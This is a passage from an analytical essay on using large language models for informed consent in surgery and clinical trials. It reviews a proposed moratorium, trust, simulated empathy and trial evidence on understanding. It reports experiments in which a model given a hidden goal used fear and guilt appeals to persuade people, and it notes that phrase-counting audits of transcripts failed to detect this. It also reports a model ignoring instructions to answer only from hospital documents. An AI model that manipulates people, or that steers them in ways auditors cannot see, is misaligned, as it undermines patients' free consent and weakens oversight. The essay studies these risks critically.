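That overstates the contrast, because researchers can record people. In *Equipoise in action*, Rooshenas, Townsend and colleagues (2015) recorded 123 consultations in six randomised trials to learn how clinicians convey equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. They compared what clinicians did with what clinicians said they did. Recording takes a lot of cooperation, however. *Conveying Equipoise during Recruitment for Clinical Trials*, which covers the same work, describes getting written consent from both recruiters and patients. In the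 weight-loss trial, most recruiters did not record their conversations even though the researchers encouraged them to.

A recording lets researchers check a patient's impression that a recruiter favoured one treatment. In *Maximising recruitment to a randomised controlled trial for chronic rhinosinusitis*, one patient reported that they "just got a feeling" that the recruiter preferred surgery. The researchers had a recording of that consultation and could examine every place where treatment came up. When recruiters had not recorded their conversations, the researchers had to rely on asking patients whether they had sensed a preference. With an LLM, researchers could check the words of every conversation.

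Bard would probably answer that a transcript shows what the AI wrote but not why it worked. In her account, the influence is undetectable, and even the people who write the code cannot explain it. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, provide some evidence for this in experiments with 10,101 people. In the public policy experiments, they gave the model a hidden goal. Appeals to fear or guilt and similar cues appeared in 30.3% of its replies when they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when they did not. Both versions moved people more than static information cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. An auditor who counted manipulative phrases would have rated one version far worse than the other, although they worked about equally well.

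This is a problem for anyone who hopes to police steering by reading transcripts. Recordings of human recruiters have the same limitation, because they do not show why a patient agreed either. Regulators also may not need to know why a message works. They approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided trials show what the drugs do.

Bard could also answer that transcripts come too late, because they exist only once the conversation is over. Tuskegee supports this answer, since the Public Health Service published results from the study in medical journals for decades and this record did not protect the men. I think this is her stronger answer, but it supports testing a system before use and giving someone the power to stop it, not necessarily a ban.

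### Who gains from enrolment

The same LLM is more worrying when used by a company that profits from each completed trial than when used by someone with no stake in the result. Bard quotes a researcher who calls recruitment "the chief bottleneck in the drug development process". That is still largely true. The Milken Institute (2026) told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the trial system persistently fails to enrol enough participants from real-world populations. The MRCT Center's *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (2026) describes recruitment as often the slowest and most expensive stage of a trial, and therefore a frequent target for AI.

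Bard is especially concerned about pressure to recruit Black participants. She writes that many experts think low enrolment reflects a rational distrust based on experience of discrimination in health care. On that view, software that overcomes reluctance would weaken a reasonable defence among the people the rules were written to protect. She points to firms that promise to "accelerate recruitment" in under-represented populations. The consultancy BRG's *How AI Can Help Satisfy FDA’s Drug Device Diversity Requirements* is another example of such marketing.

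The marketing shows demand for AI in recruitment, but not that anyone uses it to manipulate people. Bard concedes that it is impossible to know what kind of AI these firms use. A program that searches medical records for eligible patients could help a sponsor meet a diversity target without persuading anybody.

The politics have also shifted since she wrote. The pressure she described remains, but it is less consistent than it was in 2023. AJMC (2026) reports that the Trump administration has removed diversity language from FDA guidance, while a report accompanying a House-passed funding bill tells the agency to keep enforcing the law that requires diversity plans. PharmaTimes (2026) says that the timing of final guidance is uncertain but that large companies have mostly made such plans routine.

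Stopping sponsors from controlling the consent system would be a narrower remedy for the incentive problem than a moratorium. A university or an independent body could write the instructions and choose the model, and the sponsor would supply only the facts of the study. This would not address unintended steering, but it would take control away from the party with the most to gain from steering.

### What would end the moratorium

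Bard wants the ban to last until more is known about how to mitigate AI persuasion. She does not say how much more, or who would decide, but her objections imply some conditions. Someone would have to be able to detect when a consent system steers people and limit that steering. A committee would need grounds for trusting the system before the first participant used it.

Researchers could gather part of this evidence by randomly assigning people to the consent system or to a fixed, approved explanation containing the same facts, then comparing enrolment and tested understanding. If the system raised enrolment without improving understanding, that would be a warning sign. If it changed neither much across several trials and different groups of participants, the case for a ban would be considerably weaker. The result would be harder to interpret if both rose, because people who understand a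 study better may have good reasons to join it.

Such a test would not have to go out of date quickly, although Bard might object that it would, since she describes software that "learns as it is used". An LLM adapts to what a person has typed in the conversation, but its developer can keep the underlying model fixed, and a committee could require a new test before any update. A harder objection is that an average can hide opposite effects in different people. A system might push anxious patients towards joining and put off confident ones, and the average would look neutral.

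Bard does not appear to have restated or revised her proposal since 2023. Later work addresses the worry about steering but mostly asks for conditions instead of a ban. *Ethical Considerations if AI Tools Are Used for Informed Consent* (2025) suggests that IRBs ask where a tool gets its information. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* calls for approved content, disclosure and a way to reach site staff. Bard cited the European Union's proposed prohibition in support, but the EU has since settled on a narrower one. Akbulut and colleagues note that its AI Act forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A person who joins a low-risk study because of a chatbot's tone may not have suffered significant harm, but under Bard's argument that person's consent would still be defective.

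## The case for keeping a person in the conversation

Many writers on AI and consent would let AI explain the procedure and answer questions, as long as a human then talks with the patient and accepts the decision. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* recommends using AI to prepare patients before an appointment and handle common questions, with a clinician leading the consent itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a narrative review, takes a similar view on the grounds that AI cannot establish whether the patient has capacity, is choosing voluntarily, or has finally authorised the operation.

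The hybrid Allen and her colleagues proposed for research comes close to this, but it leaves the closing conversation with a researcher optional. Making that conversation compulsory takes staff time, so it matters what the human is supposed to add. Supporters cite trust, what a person can notice, the need for someone answerable, and the danger of artificial warmth. Each reason would give the human a somewhat different job.

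### Trust between persons

*Consent-GPT* treats trust mainly as whether patients will accept the technology. It says that some may distrust an algorithm, but that consistent information could strengthen their trust over time. In *Beyond algorithmic trust*, a commentary in the same journal, Sassi, Hahn and colleagues (2024) object that this seriously underestimates the trust between people.

Medical ethics commonly describes that trust by calling the doctor a fiduciary, someone who holds power on another person's behalf and must use it for that person's good. Ludewigs, Narchi and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician*, apply this idea to informed consent. They start from the common understanding that the relationship rests on the doctor's personal commitment and on mutual trust. A patient who relies on her surgeon in this way expects correct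 figures, but also expects the surgeon to care how things turn out for her. An LLM may well supply correct figures, but it has made no personal commitment to her.

The junior doctor may not have made much of one either. Patients often meet the delegate for the first time shortly before surgery, and *Consent-GPT* points out that neither the delegate nor the app will perform the operation. If Sassi and colleagues are right, their objection also counts against much of current practice. Allen and colleagues' survey of 376 people is consistent with this. Participants who said that delegation would make them doubt the surgeon's motives also tended to rate the consent as less valid, and the correlation was similar for the junior doctor (r = −0.49) and the AI (r = −0.46). These correlations don't show which kind of delegation caused more doubt.

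The argument from trust is strongest for the surgeon, who has met the patient and will operate on her. It gives little reason to prefer a clinician she doesn't know to an app, provided the surgeon talks with her before and after the consent conversation. In research, a patient's trust in her doctor may even undermine informed consent by encouraging the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a study is designed to benefit her personally.

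### What a person can notice

*On the risks of depersonalizing consent and the safe implementation of LLMs* (Hildebrand, 2025) lists problems that a conscientious, trained clinician can handle and that could get worse without one. They include pressure from relatives, the inflexibility of LLMs in unusual situations, and the loss of the comfort that human empathy provides. Pressure from relatives is probably the most serious for consent, because it can undermine the patient's choice without showing in anything she types.

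Jane's simulated conversation in *Consent-GPT* contains a possible case of pressure from a partner. After she mentions not wanting to upset her partner, the model's recommendations include "a thorough discussion with your partner". That is sensible advice for most couples, but if her partner is the one pushing for the sterilisation, it sends her back to the source of the pressure. A doctor could ask her, with her partner out of the room, what would happen at home if she said no. A newer model might well ask the same question, but a text app on her phone cannot detect whether someone else is reading the screen.

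This advantage matters only if clinicians use it. According to *Consent-GPT*, a junior doctor taking consent typically does not formally assess capacity, which staff assume in most adults, and checks voluntariness only by asking whether the patient is willing to proceed. The treating surgeon makes a fuller assessment if they have concerns. The Leipzig anaesthetists sat opposite their patients and could barely tell who had understood. They may have been better at noticing fear or pressure, which the study did not measure. A perceptive person can add the most by noticing pressure, because a short quiz can reveal a misunderstanding but will not reliably reveal that a husband is bullying the patient.

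Patients also read their doctors' body language. One participant in the survey by Allen and colleagues thought that Robin "might have read body cues" and asked more questions with a live doctor. Most of this debate assumes that the patient types, but AI models now accept speech and video, so a consent system could in principle detect a long pause before "yes" or a relative who keeps answering for the patient. Interpreting these cues is harder than detecting them, since a pause may mean doubt, a patient looking for her glasses or a bad connection.

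Researchers could compare clinicians with a video system by showing both the same recorded consent conversations, asking each to identify the patients who had doubts or felt pressured, and checking the answers against what patients said in private afterwards. Without such a study, it is hard to say how much advantage clinicians would keep over a system that can see the patient. Cameras would also revive Bard's worry, because a system that detects hesitation could use it to persuade the patient to agree.

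### Someone to answer for what was said

A patient who suffers a complication that nobody mentioned may want whoever informed her to explain what happened and admit the mistake. This moral claim is separate from the question of whom she can sue. In the simulation, Jane accuses the app of lying about pain, and it replies, "I apologise if you feel that you didn't receive the complete information". A doctor might offer the same evasive apology, but Jane could hold the doctor to account for it.

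Allen and colleagues concede much of this in their survey paper. They write that on many philosophical accounts an AI cannot "take" consent, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. They also assume that clinicians will continue to assess capacity and voluntariness, and will validate any consent obtained with AI. So there is little dispute about who should accept the patient's decision, but there is disagreement about whether that person has to talk with the patient properly or can mostly rely on the record.

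Making a surgeon answerable for an AI's consent conversation is not enough, because signing an unread transcript gives the patient someone to blame afterwards without protecting her beforehand. Surgeons already answer for leaflets that somebody else wrote, but a leaflet is the same for every patient, so the surgeon only has to read it once. An LLM gives each patient different answers, and a surgeon who approves a conversation without reading it is vouching for words she doesn't know. Allen and colleagues also warn that clinicians may rely too heavily on AI, and that the risk is greatest where the work is fast and attention is short.

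A short conversation could fix this in less time than reading two weeks of messages. If the patient explains in her own words what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what else she could choose, the surgeon can tell what she now believes, wherever she learned it. The surgeon would still miss some errors, such as a wrong figure that never comes up, so the system itself would still need checks.

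### Warmth as a setting

Consent conversations are often frightening, and an LLM can produce endless comforting replies. In *Large language models for surgical informed consent*, Rudra, Balke and colleagues distinguish two ways a system might respond to a patient's feelings. "Active" empathy means simulating an emotional response, which risks giving the patient an illusion of connection. "Passive" empathy, the only kind they would allow, means recognising signs of fear or uncertainty and alerting a clinician. In *Simulated empathy in surgical informed consent*, a 2025 blog post about the paper, Rudra asks whether a chatbot's apparent empathy could give patients false comfort or subtly manipulate their decisions.

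AI can easily sound warm. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, includes eight studies that measured empathy, which generally found LLM replies at least as empathetic as physicians' replies. In one, clinicians who did not know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians' answers. The questions came from an online forum, where doctors are unlikely to be at their most empathetic. In another, 64 patients rated answers to real patient questions, and ChatGPT averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy, against 2.70 for expert physicians.

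*Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes* concludes that ChatGPT's empathetic wording depends on the prompt, having found that ChatGPT produced such wording when the researchers explicitly asked for it. The hospital or sponsor that writes a consent system's instructions can thus choose how comforting it is. Doctors also put on a bedside manner, but a doctor's kindness, unlike an app's configured kindness, is some evidence of how that doctor will treat the patient later.

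The distinction between active and passive empathy is hard to maintain in practice. Suppose a patient writes at eleven at night that she is terrified of not waking up from the anaesthetic. A passive system alerts a clinician, who may not see the message until morning. Answering her with only a statistic in the meantime seems cruel, and a sentence acknowledging her fear would hardly deceive a patient who knows she is using software. A narrower rule might work better, one that forbids the system to claim feelings or personal concern, or to offer reassurance that the medical facts don't support.

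### Thirty-six hip patients in Berlin

Donner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, tested AI in real consent consultations at the Charité hospital. Between May and July 2024, they enrolled 36 patients about to have a hip replacement. The first 12 had an ordinary consultation, the next 12 had one with ChatGPT, and the last 12 had one with ChatGPT plus retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which drew on the hospital's own document about the operation.

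In every group, a doctor explained the operation and its risks, and patients then asked questions. In the AI groups, the doctor typed each question into ChatGPT, read the answer aloud word for word, and corrected any errors at the end of the session. Physicians also rated the AI's answers and marked hallucinations, but did not rate the doctors' answers in the ordinary consultations.

| | Doctor only | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with RAG |
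| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions asked by all 12 patients | 20 | 39 | 52 |
| Answers with hallucinations | Not rated | 15 (38%) | 5 (10%) |
| Average length of an AI answer | None given | 283 words | 91 words |
| Preference for a less accurate doctor over a more accurate AI alone (1 = slight, 2 = moderate) | 1.25–1.42 | 1.75–2.33 | 0.58–0.83 |

RAG made the answers shorter and much more accurate. In four of the five remaining errors, the hospital's document did not cover the question, and the model answered anyway despite instructions to use only the document. Physicians classed two of the five errors as alarming. In one alarming answer in the study, about a dislocated hip, ChatGPT described taking images after doctors had put the joint back, but an X-ray has to come first to rule out a fracture. The model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so current error rates may be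 lower.

The best argument here for having a doctor present is that someone caught the mistakes, which patients apparently could not be relied on to do. In the group using ChatGPT without RAG, more than a third of the answers contained errors, yet satisfaction with the information was no lower after the questions than before. But the patients heard these answers in a doctor's voice, which may have made the answers more convincing.

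The patients had only a slight to moderate preference for a doctor. The preference was weakest in the RAG group, but the groups already differed before anyone had used the AI, so RAG may not be the reason. No patient experienced an AI working alone, so they were comparing a familiar consultation with an imagined one.

The researchers filled the groups in order of arrival, so anything that changed over those weeks, including the doctors' growing familiarity with the tool, could have affected the comparison. Twelve patients per group is far too few to establish safety. If a harm occurred in none of 12 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Donner and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it is most useful for suggesting questions for a larger trial. Their recommendation to use RAG only alongside a physician is reasonable, but they did not test RAG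 without one.

### Do people speak more freely to a machine?

A human in the conversation can also make consent worse. Patients may keep quiet because the surgeon looks busy, or agree because they find it awkward to refuse someone who has been kind to them. If people defer less to software, requiring them to talk to a person could bring back pressure the software had removed.

The increase in questions in Berlin does not establish this. Donner and colleagues suggest that patients may have felt more comfortable, autonomous or curious with the chatbot, but every question still went through the doctor, so privacy from the doctor cannot explain the increase. Allen and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be sharing embarrassing health information with the AI or the junior doctor, but they report only how comfort related to perceived validity, not whom participants would rather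 tell.

*Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides more detailed evidence on power. The study randomly assigned people in the US to give consent to an online survey about social media either through a chatbot called Rumi or by reading a form, and analysed data from 238 people who completed the study. Rumi went through the form's text section by section, invited questions and recorded the decision. It was closer to a rule-based chatbot than to an LLM, since the researchers had written or checked its answers about the study beforehand and AI mainly helped match questions to those answers.

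People using Rumi spent an average of 7.75 minutes on consent, compared with 1.24 minutes for those using the form, and scored 61% on comprehension questions, compared with 46%. They also saw their relationship with the researcher as more of a partnership (4.26 versus 3.63 on a seven-point scale). Their answers to the survey's open questions were more relevant, clear and specific, which may suggest that they spoke more freely, though the study doesn't show this directly. According to the abstract, the chatbot promoted feelings of agency, but the small difference in scores for agency and control (5.15 versus 5.04) was not statistically significant.

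Xiao and colleagues did not include a group who talked to a human, so their results show that a chatbot can feel more equal than a form, but not whether it feels more equal than a nurse. People also have little reason to be deferential in a harmless online survey. Refusal is the behaviour that matters most, but only two people explicitly declined to take part, both in the chatbot group, which is too few to support a conclusion.

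Participants who used Rumi trusted the researcher more to handle their data properly (5.60 against 4.92), although the researcher and the data policy were the same for everyone. This result could be a warning as much as a success. Some of the added trust may come from understanding the study better, but comprehension was only weakly related to how participants saw their relationship with the researcher (r = 0.21). Xiao and colleagues also suggest that Rumi's human-like manner built rapport. If so, a chatbot's manner led participants to trust someone they had never met, which is close to what Rudra fears. Xiao and colleagues urge extreme caution about unwanted persuasion if developers personalise such chatbots.

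How candid patients are with an app also depends on who will see the transcript. In the simulated conversation, Jane asks the app to keep the operation off her medical records, and it refuses. She might not realise that the whole exchange, including her remark about her partner, will go to her doctor. If a patient tells an app that she is agreeing only to please her husband, her clinician badly needs to know, yet she may have said it because no clinician was there. Before patients type anything, the hospital should tell them what it will pass on, even if some then say less.

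## Do AI conversations improve understanding?

Patients who use a consent system mostly feel at least as well informed as patients who don't. It is much less certain whether they know more, because most trials asked patients or clinicians for their opinions, and only a few tested patients' knowledge.

The most informative recent trial took place at a teaching hospital in Singapore. In *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact*, Ke (2026) randomly assigned 130 adults awaiting planned surgery to two groups. One group used PEAR (Preoperative Education of Anaesthesia Risks), a multilingual RAG system that bases its answers on the hospital's consent materials, before the standard consultation about the anaesthetic. The other group had only the consultation. Afterwards, patients rated three things on five-point scales.

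| What patients rated | Difference (PEAR group minus control group) | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their understanding of the risks | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.13 |
| Their confidence in the anaesthesia plan | −0.05 | −0.22 to 0.13 |
| Their ability to recall and explain key risks | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 |

Ke had decided in advance to call the groups equivalent if the trial ruled out a difference of half a point or more in either direction. All three results met that standard.

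### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test checks whether the observed difference between two groups would be unlikely if the groups were really the same. A finding of "no significant difference" may mean that they are the same, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the groups differ by at least an amount large enough to matter. Researchers choose this amount, called the margin, before they see the results. The data then have to rule out a difference that large in either direction. Researchers test each direction separately, with a 5% chance of error in each test, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

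The margin in Ke's trial was −0.5 to 0.5. For understanding of the risks, the interval was −0.19 to 0.13, so it would be surprising if PEAR patients really rated their understanding more than a fifth of a point lower than the other patients did. The interval that comes closest to either limit reaches 0.32, in PEAR's favour.

A smaller trial could easily have failed this test. With 12 patients instead of 130 and the same spread of ratings, the interval would have extended roughly 0.6 points on each side, so the trial could not have ruled out a half-point difference even if the two groups had given identical average ratings. An ordinary test on the same 12 patients would then have found no significant difference, which a careless reader might have taken as evidence that the groups did not differ.

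A margin of half a point on a five-point scale is fairly generous here, because most patients gave similar answers. The widths of the intervals imply that their ratings had a standard deviation of around 0.6 points, so half a point is about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large difference. The choice of margin hardly affects the main result, because the intervals would also have fitted inside a margin of 0.35.

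### Everyone saw the anaesthetist

The trial does not show that PEAR could replace the consultation, because both groups had one. The final ratings would have been equal even if patients had learned nothing from PEAR and everything from the anaesthetist. The consultation could also have corrected any errors PEAR made.

Patients still felt as well informed, even though staff spent 19.3 minutes less per patient on the consultation and its documentation combined. Ke estimates the net benefit to the hospital at 0.99 million Singapore dollars (about US$0.78 million) a year. Much of the time saved probably came from paperwork, since the median anaesthesia talk in the Leipzig study lasted only 16 minutes. Clinicians found inaccuracies in the documentation in 16.9% of encounters, though none was worse than moderate. Ke treats this as a reason to keep clinicians involved.

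Ke also makes the stronger suggestion that PEAR had established patients' understanding by itself, before they met a clinician. Patients rated their understanding straight after using PEAR, and these ratings were not significantly different from the control group's ratings after its consultation. But a non-significant difference does not show that the ratings were equivalent, and Ke reports an equivalence result only for the ratings after the consultation.

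Ke could probably pass the equivalence test using the earlier ratings. In a trial of this size, with ratings this similar, almost any non-significant difference would also fall within half a point. But we would still learn little about what patients knew, because all these figures are ratings. Even for the third item, patients only reported whether they could recall and explain the risks, and were not asked to do so.

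The Leipzig researchers did ask their patients about three basic points, and more than half got at least one wrong. If the Singapore patients were similar, equal ratings could mean that the two groups understood equally little. Ke could have learned much more by asking patients the Leipzig questions before and after the consultation, which would have taken a few minutes.

In the trial, 63% of participants preferred AI-assisted education to traditional education. That preference matters to a hospital deciding what to offer.

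### The earlier trials

Older trials used models now several generations out of date, so their results probably understate how well a current model can explain an operation. The trials are still useful as examples of good and bad ways to measure understanding.

*Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography* (Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) compared conventional consent with consent through a chatbot running ChatGPT-3, one of the weakest models studied. The patients were about to have their first coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Afterwards they completed a satisfaction questionnaire and another that scored whether they understood the risks correctly, which is the strongest measure used in these studies. The chatbot group understood the risks better (p < 0.001), while satisfaction did not differ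 significantly (p = 0.581).

A study that asked only about satisfaction would have found no difference. The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap in knowledge, but it does not measure the size of the gap. Oddly, later trials with much better models mostly went back to asking for opinions.

*Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice* (Chung, Sidhom et al., 2025) compared nine men who used ChatGPT in addition to the usual consultation with nine who had only the consultation. Clinicians rated the ChatGPT group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10 and the other group's at 6.7 (p = 0.047). The ChatGPT group's consultations were also shorter, at 7.7 minutes against 10.6. The other group's ratings varied far more (a standard deviation of 2.8, against 1.0), and in a group of nine, two or three low ratings could account for much of the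 gap. Given the Leipzig result, a clinician's rating would be weak evidence even from a much larger trial.

Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomly assigned 60 knee-replacement patients in Guangzhou to two groups, and 55 completed the study. In one group, the surgeon answered patients' questions as usual. In the other, the doctor shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, and staff typed it into GPT-4. The doctor then interpreted the answer for the patient, acting as an intermediary like the doctors in the Berlin hip study. Staff opened a new chat for every question, so GPT-4 could not build on its earlier answers or ask patients to clarify their questions.

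Gan and colleagues measured what they call comprehension of the operation with a single question, which patients answered on the day they went home, on a scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". The ChatGPT group averaged 4.22 out of 5 and the control group 3.43. By then patients knew how their operation had gone, which could have affected their answers. A patient could also be very satisfied with the explanation but wrong about the risk of infection. The trial required a family member under 50 to be present during consent, and the patients were 73 on average, so some may have relied on a younger relative to understand the explanation.

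The patients' questions are perhaps the more useful finding. Patients most often asked how long an artificial joint lasts (50 times), how soon they would be able to walk (49) and what to watch out for after surgery (48). Questions about infection, blood clots and damage to nerves or vessels made up about a quarter of the ten most frequent questions. Patients in ordinary consent know least about the risks, and a system that only answers what they ask could leave them just as uninformed about those risks.

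*Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024) has the weakest design. Its 86 participants pretended to be patients awaiting a tonsillectomy and talked to GPT-4 for 15 to 20 minutes. In a survey afterwards, 71% said they felt adequately informed, 86% found the information clear and 57% would recommend the process. There was no comparison group that went through ordinary consent. Some participants were nurses and surgical staff, who may have felt informed about tonsillectomy before they started. Participants also pointed out that the system did not check whether they understood.

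### Calmer patients may not know more

Gan and colleagues measured anxiety as their main outcome, and GPT-4 seems to have reduced it. The two groups started with almost equal scores, but after consent, patients in the ChatGPT group scored 10.48 on a standard anxiety scale that runs to 21, against 12.75 in the control group. The difference remained five days after surgery.

A larger trial from China suggests the same. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes a study of 268 men about to have their prostates removed at Fudan University's cancer centre in Shanghai. Researchers assigned them by hospital room, 138 to LLM-assisted communication and 130 to standard communication. Assigning by room makes patients less likely to share answers across groups, but it gives the trial less statistical power than assigning them individually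 would, because men in the same room may resemble or influence one another.

Between April and November 2025, the patients asked 3,507 questions, about 13 each. Median anxiety afterwards was 3.5 in the AI group and 6.5 in the control group, on a questionnaire that also has a maximum score of 21. Doctors reported a lower workload and spent 10.8 minutes communicating with each patient instead of 19.4. In an exploratory analysis, anxiety fell even when patients had only the AI's answers, without a consultation. Patients also completed a questionnaire about their view of their illness, but the published account includes no test of what they knew about the operation.

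Reducing fear is worthwhile in itself, but it is a poor guide to understanding. A patient who has just grasped that an operation could leave him incontinent may reasonably feel worse, and reassuring language could lower anxiety without teaching patients anything. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, the systematic review from September 2026, includes a study that compared AI-written information about pain relief with traditional leaflets. The AI's text had a more positive tone than the leaflets, which were more serious. If the same was true of the answers in Guangzhou and Shanghai, their tone may explain some of the reduction in anxiety.

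### Would a comic have done as well?

Most of these trials compared AI with ordinary consent, which is easy to improve on. A patient who spends another 15 minutes on the risks, in any format, will probably know more about them.

Angiography is a useful comparison because researchers have tested other consent aids for it. Cardiovascular Business reports on a randomised trial of 121 patients in which those who got a comic about the procedure in addition to the usual consent scored 11.5 out of 13 on a quiz, against 9.1 for the rest. Patients can read a comic at their own speed and reread the hard parts, an advantage that supporters of AI consent systems also claim.

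Short films seem to help as well. *Animation-supported consent for urgent angiography and angioplasty* describes the introduction of animations in several languages at nine district hospitals, for patients who needed urgent transfer to a heart centre. Before the change, 7 of 100 patients reported understanding the risks, compared with 61 of 100 afterwards. The study was not randomised and relied on reported understanding, so the true gain may be smaller, but the starting point of 7% shows how poorly ordinary consent can inform patients.

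Goldschmitt and colleagues concluded that digital tools in general can improve understanding, but most of the studies they reviewed did not involve AI. An AI consent system takes more work to check than a comic and can give patients false information that nobody has reviewed, so it should improve understanding more than a comic does. The advantage of a conversation is that patients can ask about their own case. To find out whether this helps, a good trial would give one group the AI system and the other a well-made comic or film with the same facts, then test everyone's understanding.

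AI can also help write the fixed material. Carey's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports on research at Ankara Bilkent City Hospital, where Ural Koç and colleagues studied ChatGPT-written forms for two complex radiology procedures. Patients' tested comprehension was 82.9% with these forms and 77.3% without them. The gain is modest, but an expert can review such a form before any patient reads it.

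Easier text does not guarantee better understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study in which an LLM shortened the sentences in information about liver surgery. Two readability scores improved, but reviewers rated the description of the risks lower than before. None of the review's studies of surgical documents showed that patients understood more.

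### Consent to research

There does not yet seem to be a randomised trial in which people deciding whether to join a real clinical study talked to an LLM. *RESPECT* presents a system built for such conversations, but evaluates it mainly on accuracy, safety and stakeholders' opinions. The closest evidence comes from chatbots whose answers people had approved in advance.

*Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) studied Gia, the rule-based chatbot that reportedly shortened consent by 11 days. Families with a suspected but undiagnosed genetic condition could join a study seeking its cause. Between June and December 2022, 74 families began consent by talking to staff and 54 chose Gia. The median conversation lasted 76 minutes with staff and 44 minutes with Gia, including any breaks users took.

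In the traditional process, a trained staff member judged whether the participant had understood enough. The team replaced that judgement with a ten-question quiz. If a user got a question wrong, Gia explained the correct answer and repeated the question at the end. A second wrong answer alerted the staff. Of the 59 people who took the quiz, 76% passed at the first attempt and another 20% at the second. The team contacted the two people who failed twice, or their guardians.

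As a safeguard, this is better than what most patients get from a person. It caught two people whom a hurried conversation might well have missed. It is less convincing as a measure of understanding. For example, the quiz asked whether there were any risks, and the right answer was that there may be. On the first attempt, 55 of 59 people got this right, but naming a risk is much harder, as the pooled figures from Tam and colleagues show. Some of those who passed the second time may have remembered the correction without understanding it. The question people most often got wrong was whether they would benefit from taking part, which seven of the 59 missed.

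The pass rate also can't be compared with anything, because only Gia's users took the quiz. These users had chosen the chatbot, so they may have been more comfortable with reading and technology than the families who preferred to talk. Savage and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and say that a proper trial should time both kinds of conversation and give both groups the same quiz.

Xiao and colleagues came closer to this by giving the same test to people who used their chatbot, Rumi, and people who read a form. The chatbot group scored higher on multiple-choice comprehension questions that required more than repeating the text, such as what to do if you want to withdraw. The researchers also planted two irrelevant details in the consent text, a video with an orange cat and a blue background, and later asked people to pick out the colours. Chatbot users did better on this too,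 which suggests they had read more of the text.

Both groups received the same consent text, so differences in content do not explain why the chatbot group did better. They may have done better simply because the chatbot kept them there longer. Participants asked the chatbot 449 questions, and it answered about 86% of them. Just over half the questions were about the study, and the rest included small talk and questions about what the chatbot could do. Xiao and colleagues designed the study to measure the effect of the whole experience, so their results do not show whether the answers helped or whether people just read more carefully when the text arrived in pieces.

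Two pieces of research on AI-written material for trials do not test conversations. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said that they understood more afterwards and were more interested. Greater interest may help recruitment, but it is not evidence of better understanding. GPT-4 also wrote multiple-choice questions about the forms, which agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time, so testing participants need not take much work. PlainTrial's *AI-Driven Consent Simplification Study* lists a pilot of simplified consent text that began in January 2026 and aims to recruit 230 people. Comprehension is among the topics it studies.

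### Many people never open the chat

A chatbot can only inform the people who use it. In the BRIDGE trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,554 patients to a chatbot offered before genetic testing. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* reports that 468 of them (30%) started the chat and 391 finished it. Of those who started, 98% preferred English and 93% lived in urban areas.

The chat offered nine optional topics. Of those who finished, 77% opened the one on the basics of genetics, but only 2.6% opened the one on what a positive result means and 1.5% the one on gene mutations. A patient facing a genetic test would seem to badly need to know what a positive result means. People who don't know what matters have trouble choosing what to read, and they will have the same trouble choosing what to ask an LLM.

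Low uptake can also make a consent system look better than it is. Suppose the 30% who open it learn a lot, and the hospital shortens the consultation for everyone. Average scores among users would rise, while the other 70% would lose some of the explanation they used to get. A trial therefore has to count everyone offered the system, including those who ignored it. Consent differs somewhat from BRIDGE because a hospital can require patients to go through the material before signing, as Gia's users had to.

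### What the results look like side by side

The reviews are more positive than the individual trials justify. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* states that patients who used conversational AI understood more than those who went through traditional consent. It cites three trials. Aydin and colleagues tested patients, but Chung and colleagues asked clinicians for their impressions, and the third trial was of a decision aid for people with knee arthritis.

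The review covers 33 studies from a search in February 2025. It could not pool any results on understanding because the studies measured it in such different ways. Readability was the only outcome that enough studies had reported in a comparable form, but chance could explain only about 2% of the variation between those five studies, so the reviewers decided against combining them. They had some concerns about bias in every randomised trial they assessed, mainly because patients and staff knew who was using AI. That is hard to avoid, and it affects patients' ratings of their own understanding more than their test scores. A patient who likes the idea of AI may rate her understanding more highly without being any better at answering a question about the risk of a stroke.

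In one study in the review, 94% of patients found GPT-4's answers about radiotherapy for prostate cancer easy to understand. The same answers scored 24 on a standard readability scale, where the US National Institutes of Health recommends at least 60 for the general public. The scale measures only word and sentence length, so it may overstate the difficulty. Or patients may have found the text easy because they did not notice what they had missed. A few questions about the content would have shown whether patients understood it.

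The table sorts the results by who or what judged the patient's understanding.

| Study | What people used | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tested understanding** | | | |
| Aydin and colleagues | ChatGPT-3 | Conventional consent | Better understanding of risks (p < 0.001) |
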